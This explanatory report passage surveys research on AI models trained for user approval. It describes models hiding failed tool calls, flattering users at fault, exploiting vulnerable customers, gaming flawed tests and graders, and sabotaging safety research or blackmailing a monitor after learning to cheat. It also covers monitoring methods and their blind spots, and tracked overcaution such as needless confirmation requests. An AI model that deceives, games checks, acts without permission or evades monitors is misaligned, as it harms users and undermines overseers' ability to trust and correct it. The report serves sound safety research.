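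The researchers first tried to prevent the harm by mixing in standard safety data, up to three-quarters of the training examples. This barely reduced harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the benchmark scores. A developer who relied on the benchmarks would have concluded that the problem had shrunk.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful examples, yet the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline ones. In the booking setting, the judge could see the failed tool call and was instructed to count hiding errors as deception. The chatbot stopped claiming success and learned to talk users out of booking, for instance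 by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Customers would eventually have discovered the false claims, but a customer who decides against the trip may never learn that the tool failed.

A developer could find overt harm by running the same kind of judge on conversations like those used in training, but outsiders usually do not have those conversations. The judge also often missed the subtler steering in the booking and advice settings.

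The experiment shows that training for approval alone can produce targeted harm, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in real products. The researchers chose settings where they expected problems, made the booking tool fail every time, and arranged for risky choices in the advice setting to turn out well in the short run. A simulator may also reward behavior that few people would. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful, so the result is not limited to one model, but these models are small by current standards. Repeating the experiment on real people with addictions would be hard to defend ethically.

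Feedback from a few users can also affect everyone else who uses the model. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small number of malicious ratings is enough to make a model repeat false information.

### When the chatbot cannot tell users apart

Real users do not always reveal what they want to hear. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give emotional support to simulated users whose goals were hidden from it, and rewarded it based on how the user felt at the end. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied the share of these users from zero to 50%.

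The researchers tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, half of them by writers whom readers had judged to be at fault. Before training, the model told about 34% of these writers that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this figure almost unchanged, but each additional 10 percentage points of validation-seekers among the users raised it by about 3 to 4 points. Validation-seekers made up 24.6% of the user pool that the researchers took from earlier work, which was enough to produce the effect.

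The model could still distinguish people who were at fault from people who were not, but it had become more likely to side with both. Asking for honesty did not measurably reduce this effect. Among writers at fault, the model's tendency to side with them rose 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong and 13 points when they made no request.

When the researchers stated each user's goal during training, the model mostly targeted users who wanted validation instead. It sided with them at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the others. The same reward can therefore concentrate harm on a few people or spread a smaller harm over everyone, depending on what information the model has about users. Examining groups of users separately would help find concentrated harm. To find widespread harm, a developer needs a baseline from before the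 training, because no group stands out.

Standard tests failed to detect the change here too. On a common sycophancy benchmark, the trained models scored within about 4 points of the original, while their endorsement of people at fault rose by 6 to 25 points. Zhang and colleagues also examined emotional-support models that other teams had released. When people at fault asked for honesty, five of the six usable models sided with them more often than the models they were built from did. Those models also differed in their data and training methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

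More direct evidence shows that newer and larger models can single out vulnerable people, at least when following instructions. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models hidden sales goals and had simulated customers mention a difficulty or its opposite. In one case, an airline customer short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. The model recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no sales goal, but when told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

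Twelve of the 15 models used distress or money trouble in this way. One recent model, GPT-6.1-sol, almost never pushed the hidden goal. These models were following a prompt, so the study does not show that training on feedback would teach them to do the same. It does suggest that the behaviour is hard to recognise. Language models asked to tell exploitative sales talk from ordinary sales talk were right at most 62% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained for the task reached 79%.

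### What people think of flattering advice

Studies with simulated users do not establish whether real people reward flattery. In October 2025, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), published in *Science* the following March, added a third experiment and brought the total to 2,405 people.

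In the most realistic of the three experiments, 800 people each described a quarrel from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that took their side or one that did not. The chatbot that took people's side endorsed their actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

| Live chat about a real quarrel | Flattering compared with unflattering chatbot |
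|---|---|
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher |
| Intention to use the chatbot again | 13% higher |
| Belief that one was in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10% lower |

A company that compared these two chatbots on ratings and return visits would choose the flattering one. It would not see the results in the lower two rows unless it had asked those questions. In the experiments with invented quarrels, participants read advice and then wrote to the other person. Of those who read unflattering advice, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read flattering advice.

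Collecting more ratings, or better ones, would not solve this. People rate a reply before they see its consequences, and without seeing the franker reply they might have received. The other person in the quarrel, who may now never get an apology, does not rate the reply at all. The advice also changes the standard by which people judge it, because someone who has just been persuaded by a chatbot that they were right will consider its verdict accurate. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

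These experiments compared taking someone's side with disapproving of what they did, so part of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot. Participants discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. Those with the flattering chatbot found the conversations more helpful throughout, but over the three weeks they were less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with other people. The effect is small and appears on one self-reported measure, and no single conversation's rating could have revealed it. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried unlabelled flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots,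 and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one.

Other evidence is more reassuring. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people tasks such as investing money or dividing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who had talked to it ended up 0.22 standard deviations less divided than people who had not. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the opposite.

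The chatbot's information probably outweighed its flattery. When Conlon and Schwardmann made it more flattering, much of the benefit disappeared, but choices were still no more divided than without a chatbot. Whether flattering advice looks harmful therefore depends on the baseline, because it can be worse than frank advice and still better than none. Decisions about money may differ from quarrels with a friend, though.

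Participants also found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable. People may like some flattery without wanting more and more of it, which would limit how far their ratings push a model toward flattery. But that limit applies to the average user, and the average user was treated well in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Harmful habits can carry over to tasks where they were never rewarded. One of the models that Williams and colleagues trained only on advice conversations also lied consistently about bookings. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported a more serious case, in which they used reinforcement learning to train models on real coding environments that contained exploitable flaws. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat on the coding tasks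 also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to accept their training.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the spread of misbehavior from cheating to unrelated scenarios, using an open model of 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that correct code would fail, and the prompt mentioned tricks such as ending the program before the tests ran. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated almost every time by the end. It also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, including one where it could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system and another where it could invent a legal violation to frame a colleague. In runs where it never learned to cheat, its behavior in these scenarios did not get worse.

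A small change to the training prompt, known as inoculation prompting, greatly reduced the spread. The researchers told the model during training that passing the tests was its only goal and that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated, but it behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned to cheat. The usual explanation is that a model has already learned to associate cheating with bad character in earlier training, and that cheating with permission does not strengthen this association. Inoculation prompting was the most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested. Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit, so its effect may depend on the model or the setting.

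Inoculation prompting also does not stop a model from learning to write code that passes its tests without working, and can even make it learn this faster. Scores on the coding tasks stay high, and the product still contains the faulty code.

Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection in advance. They trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model then expressed this view in interviews and defended it in debates. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models trained without the documents. Its average misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Interviews with the model would have suggested that the remedy had worked, much as the benchmarks did after Williams and colleagues added safety data.

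### How often models exploit flawed tasks

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested finished models, whereas the experiments above trained models to misbehave. It used eight settings built so that a model can score well by doing something its developers or users did not intend. Every leading model tested did so at least occasionally in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and two Claude models had the lowest. Most of the models date from 2025, so the results don't show how often the strongest models of late 2026 do this.

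In one setting, the model works in customer service and must send each customer a link for rating the conversation. It can raise its score by not sending the link to angry customers. Suppose 80 friendly customers would give an average of 4.8 stars and 20 angry ones 1.5 (invented figures). If everyone gets the link and uses it, the average is 4.14. If the model withholds the link from 15 of the angry customers, the average rises to 4.61, though the service is no better. As with Cursor's broken tool calls, the metric improves because the failures drop out of the data.

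To find out where the tendency comes from, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning aimed at improving their reasoning. In every pair, the later model exploited flaws more often, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. Part of the increase reflects greater ability, since some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. Letting models reason longer before answering also raised the rate overall, but the effect was weaker and varied between settings.

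Giving a model a way to decline the task, or explicitly telling it not to exploit the flaw, reduced the rate substantially but not to zero. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was in the group with the lowest rates, but it still sometimes cheated in ways a user could easily miss. In one case, it had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing. It read the grading program, saw that the program checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of the missing article. A user would have had to check the sources to notice.

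## Searches of production conversations for hidden misbehaviour

Users can't give a low rating for a fault they don't notice, and they may give a thumbs-up to one they enjoy. Developers can look for such faults by searching users' conversations. ChatGPT and Claude have far too many conversations for people to read, so language models do most of the reading, and staff examine the counts and summaries. OpenAI and Anthropic published results from several such searches in the first half of 2026.

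### ChatGPT's goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) says staff responded by checking the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in the model's metaphors and asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%.

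The numbers did not look especially alarming, and the cause went unexplained for several months. One goblin in a metaphor is harmless, even charming, so few people would have given it a thumbs-down. Unlike most bugs in a model, this one did not show up as a falling test score or a spike in a training metric.

GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, used the words even more. This time OpenAI found that mentions of goblins were concentrated in one of the personalities users can choose for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality gave 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so it mentioned them about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did ((66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5)). If the model had just picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

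Nerdy's instructions asked for playful language, which explained part of the habit. To find the rest of the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare replies generated during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with replies to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the replies with these creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The reward was a proxy for a playful style, and the model had learned to raise it by mentioning the creatures.

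Training applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. To use invented figures, if Nerdy started with 780 mentions of goblins per 100,000 responses and the rest of ChatGPT with 10, and training tripled both, the rates would become 2,340 and 30. Nerdy would still look like the only real problem, although mentions had tripled for every user.

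The habit could also pass from one model to the next. Engineers reuse some of a model's replies as training examples, so the next model learns to imitate any tic in them, creating a feedback loop that doesn't require users. When OpenAI searched the examples prepared for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

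OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and its use of the words rose again even though it never had a Nerdy personality. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the words.

The overall count showed the goblins in November but not their source. OpenAI presumably knew then which personality each user had chosen, so the same breakdown by personality might have led it to the faulty reward before GPT-5.5 began training. Leaving the matter alone was reasonable, since the harm was trivial. But a harmful habit that looked equally trivial could have reached the next model in the same way, and it would probably have been harder to count. Agreeing with people too readily, for example, has no keyword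 like "goblin" that a program can search for.

### A sum presented as a search

GPT-5.1 also used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. For example, if a user asked for 18% of £2,350, the model would enter the calculation in the browsing tool, get £423 and present the answer as the result of a search. The answer is correct, so the user has no reason to complain and may trust it more because of the apparent research.

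OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classes calculator hacking as reward hacking. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour OpenAI tracked across its GPT-5 models. It was also the only significant new one OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The arithmetic does no damage, but a model that misreports how it got an answer is a problem for anyone who needs to know whether it checked.

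### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Ordinary safety tests have trouble finding a habit like this, because testers have to think of the habit before they can test for it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a method developed at OpenAI that starts from what people actually ask. Williams also led the laboratory experiment with simulated therapy users. The method has five steps.

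1. Engineers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. Engineers write grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and then freeze them. A language model follows the instructions to count the bad replies, and the resulting rates are the forecast.
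5. If the company releases the model, the same graders count the same behaviours in real conversations, and engineers compare the results with the forecast.

Engineers can have the old and new models answer the same messages before users have access to the new one. This gives them a baseline, because differences between the replies cannot come from a change in what people ask. But the method covers only one reply, and nobody acts on it, so it cannot show what happens to users afterwards.

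The method also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled as tests 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests.

### What the forecasts got right

The researchers tried the method on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from people who allow OpenAI to use their data. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from prohibited sexual content to lying about tools. A typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast would be 15 or about 7.

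OpenAI's existing tests use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of prohibited content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while the existing tests did so in 7, about as often as guessing would. The automated audit would also have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but the researchers ran it only in retrospect. They acknowledge that catching one fairly common behaviour is limited evidence that the audit would catch others.

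A much simpler method, assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one, did surprisingly well. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this method on 11 of 20 behaviours and was no better on average. It was more accurate on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The simulation is still useful because developers mostly want warning of large changes. But before a release nobody knows which behaviours will change that much, and a forecast of a large change may be a false alarm.

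The table compares six of the forecasts with what happened.

| Bad replies per 100,000 | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hiding uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Stating something as true that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
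| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, misreporting of tools more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. The second row covers the behaviour that Cursor's engineers caught in their coding agent by monitoring its edit rate. In the third row the simulation raised a false alarm, and in the last three it missed large or moderate increases.

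These forecasts were not available when OpenAI decided to release GPT-5.4. The team registered its first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the second set without knowing the results, but too late to inform the launch. The first set was better than the existing tests on seven of nine kinds of prohibited content, but its average advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

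### The worst miss

Calculator hacking had tripled since GPT-5.2, but the forecast implied that it had almost disappeared, and was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming no change would have given an estimate that was too low by a factor of only 3.2.

To trace their errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages it had already answered after its release, then compared the simulated replies with the original ones. The model and the messages were the same, so any difference had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors, including this one. If it had imitated real conditions perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that their software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed.

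If they are right, later forecasts should be much better. But this forecast was wrong about the one behaviour the team already knew to be a new form of reward hacking, and they found the error only by counting again after the release. A developer who skipped that fifth step would have kept the reassuring figure of 1.7.

Simulation is harder for agents because their next step depends on files, websites and services that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore used a second model to invent plausible results for each tool call. OpenAI tested this method on about 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4.

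A third model was given a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to some services. After that, the third model chose wrongly 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. The team used the same approach to test GPT-5.5 before release, and OpenAI found that model more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

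OpenAI has made these deployment simulations part of its release process. Its system card for GPT-5.4 describes a pilot, and the card for GPT-5.5 reports that staff repeated the check before that model's release. In September 2026 the company cancelled a release over a model's behaviour. According to a Wall Street Journal report recounted by Pearl (2026) in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, the model was not always honest about what it had done and pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Deployment simulation counts false claims of finished work, so it could have revealed the dishonesty, but so could other tests. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI had launched the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' unease.

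### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Williams and colleagues found a serious problem with skipping the simulation and instead comparing misbehaviour in the weeks before and after a release. The rate of the typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next.

Suppose the rate of harassment in a model's replies varies between 20 and 40 per 100,000, depending on the season and the news (these figures are invented). If a new model launches after a quiet week and its first week is busy, the measured rate could double even if the two models are identical. With the same timing, a model that halved the rate under equal conditions could look no better than its predecessor.

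One weakness of the comparison is that OpenAI also changes system prompts and other settings during a release, so some of the variation under "one model" reflects real changes in how ChatGPT behaves. For the behaviours that changed most, the differences between releases were larger than those within them, so a big jump after a launch is still worth investigating. The 175% rise in goblins was a before-and-after figure, and on its own it was weak evidence about GPT-5.1. Comparing replies to the same training tasks gave much stronger evidence because it held everything else fixed.

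### Can outsiders run the same search?

Recent conversations belong to the companies, but some older ones are public. Researchers collected the WildChat dataset in 2023 and 2024 by offering free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to share their conversations. OpenAI's team had three of its newer models answer 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the results with real use.

With WildChat, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These predictions are accurate enough for an outsider to notice that something has gone badly wrong, but not to settle a dispute with the company about a moderate change. People also used chatbots differently in 2023, and WildChat contains little of the work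 that agents now do.

Outsiders can learn more when a company shares its results. Anthropic gave outside researchers output from an internal tool that analyses how people use Claude, and published that output. It reviewed their drafts for accuracy and asked for some corrections about its method, but left the conclusions to them. This arrangement still depends on the company's willingness to take part.

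### Starting from the user's mood

Deployment simulation samples conversations at random, so most of them are unremarkable. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a more selective search at OpenAI. Language model judges look for past conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, check whether something ChatGPT did might explain it, and group similar cases.

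ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec in conversations where the user's mood worsened. In one, it promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and kept giving delivery times while the user waited for hours. In another, a user made an ambiguous request for a program to delete some data from a spreadsheet, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted whole rows. Nothing in the reply revealed the mistake, and the judge recognised it only because the user ran the program and came back upset.

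Some cases were found almost by accident. A user asked ChatGPT to polish increasingly desperate messages begging another person for a gift card. The judge mistakenly attributed the distress in the messages to the user and flagged the conversation, then identified it as an apparent romance scam. Users seem not to have noticed some faults at all. Without being told what to look for, the judges also detected known differences between models, such as GPT-5's cooler tone compared with GPT-4o.

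Searching only the conversations that go badly finds more problems per conversation read, but it can still miss most of them. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 conversations go badly, and 2% of those contain rule-breaking, compared with 1% of the rest (invented figures). The search would find at most 100 of the 1,050 conversations that contain rule-breaking.

| Out of 100,000 conversations (fictional) | Number | Share that break the rules | Violations |
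|---|---|---|---|
| Mood gets worse | 5,000 | 2% | 100 |
| Mood stays the same or improves | 95,000 | 1% | 950 |

Judges who read only the first group would find at most 100 of the 1,050 violations. They would also miss violations that please people, such as lavish praise for a poor business plan, which leaves the user in a better mood. Mood is therefore useful for choosing which conversations to read first, but it is a poor measure of how well a model behaves, and OpenAI does not use it as a training target in this work.

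### Harmful conversations that users liked

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for harm regardless of the user's mood. They searched for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. For example, Claude might confirm that a user's relatives are spying on them, call a partner "toxic", or write every message a user sends in a courtship.

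One model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as coding help, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic reports severe potential to distort beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, value judgments in about 1 in 2,100, and actions in about 1 in 6,000. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate for beliefs would mean about 76,000 such conversations.

The potential for harm was concentrated in certain topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those on software, which made up about 40% of use. A company that tracked only the overall rate could see it fall because more programmers had signed up, even though advice on relationships had not improved.

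Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, whether the potential concerned beliefs, values or actions. Users had usually asked for what they got, with questions such as "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and they seldom objected to the answer.

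Among conversations with signs of actual harm, those in which users appeared to have acted or judged against their own values got fewer thumbs-up than average. Some people who had sent a message Claude wrote for them came back to say that it had not sounded like them, or that they should have trusted their intuition. But people who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations more highly than average, and most expressed no regret.

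A likely reason is that a clumsy message to a former partner can backfire within hours, while someone convinced of a conspiracy may never find out that it is false. Waiting longer for the rating would help with regretted messages but do little for false beliefs. Even people who regret a message may not return to tell the chatbot, so the study probably undercounts actual harm.

This is the best evidence so far that the pattern from laboratory experiments also exists in a real product, though it is not conclusive. People who rate conversations are not typical users, and they tend to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad. The study cannot show how the same people would have rated a franker reply. The researchers mostly measured potential harm, because they could not see what users did after the conversation ended.

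Anthropic does not train Claude directly on users' thumbs-up ratings alone, so the researchers also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and scored the answers with the preference model. Selecting the answers it favoured barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The preference model therefore favoured such replies less than users' ratings would suggest, but training Claude to score well on it would not remove the problem either.

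Among rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June, shortly after two new Claude models came out. The researchers do not attribute the increase to the models, because it built up over months and the people giving feedback may have changed. People also have less reason to report basic mistakes as models make fewer of them. Suppose 30 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 400 are complaints about basic mistakes (invented figures). If the complaints drop to 100, the disempowering share rises from 3% to 4.3% with no additional cases. Having each new model answer the same set of old conversations would help to separate these explanations.

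### What the graders cannot see

All these searches depend on a language model's judgment. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their grader's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a grader could be within one level while rating every severe case moderate. Their first filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. One grader, meant to find users who treated Claude as a master, also flagged users who had Claude call them "Master".

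Grading errors can also make a model look worse than it is. While testing GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced one poor safety score to requests to translate prohibited text, but its policies allow such translation. More capable graders do better. In Sheahan's comparison, GPT-5 found more of the real problems and judged their severity more accurately than OpenAI's older reasoning models did.

Checking a forecast after release does not reveal the cases a grader misses, because the same grader is used for both the forecast and the later count. If the true rate of some behaviour is 40 per 100,000 conversations and the grader misses half the cases, the forecast and the later count will both be 20, and the forecast will look perfect. Only people who read a sample of the conversations, including ones the grader passed, can discover the other 20.

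OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. GPT-5.4 replies that encouraged delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs occurred at a rate of 5.2 per 100,000, about ten times that threshold, so the method can count them. But a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

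Engineers can improve those odds by sampling risky conversations more heavily and then giving each one less weight in the final estimate. OpenAI's alignment blog describes LASER, a tool for choosing such conversations. The method works if the failure happens in conversations that look risky beforehand, but it can miss behaviour that earlier models were incapable of, since the old conversations may contain no request that would bring it out.

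Reviewing conversations one at a time also misses harm that builds up slowly. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may overlook a person who hands over a little more of their judgment each week. Detecting this pattern would require linking the person's conversations, which makes their privacy harder to protect.

Several of OpenAI's counts also rely on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it replies. The fourth row of the table of forecasts, for example, is a count of statements that the model treats as untrue in its reasoning. Outsiders usually can't see that reasoning, so they would see only a confident sentence and have to check the facts. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the graders in the WildChat test, the average error on misaligned behaviours rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that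 could be due to chance.

Hidden reasoning may therefore matter little for some behaviours, but it matters a great deal for deception, where the reply is designed to look honest. If a future model kept inventing facts but stopped recording this in its reasoning, the measured rate would fall both in the forecast and after release, and the two figures would still agree.
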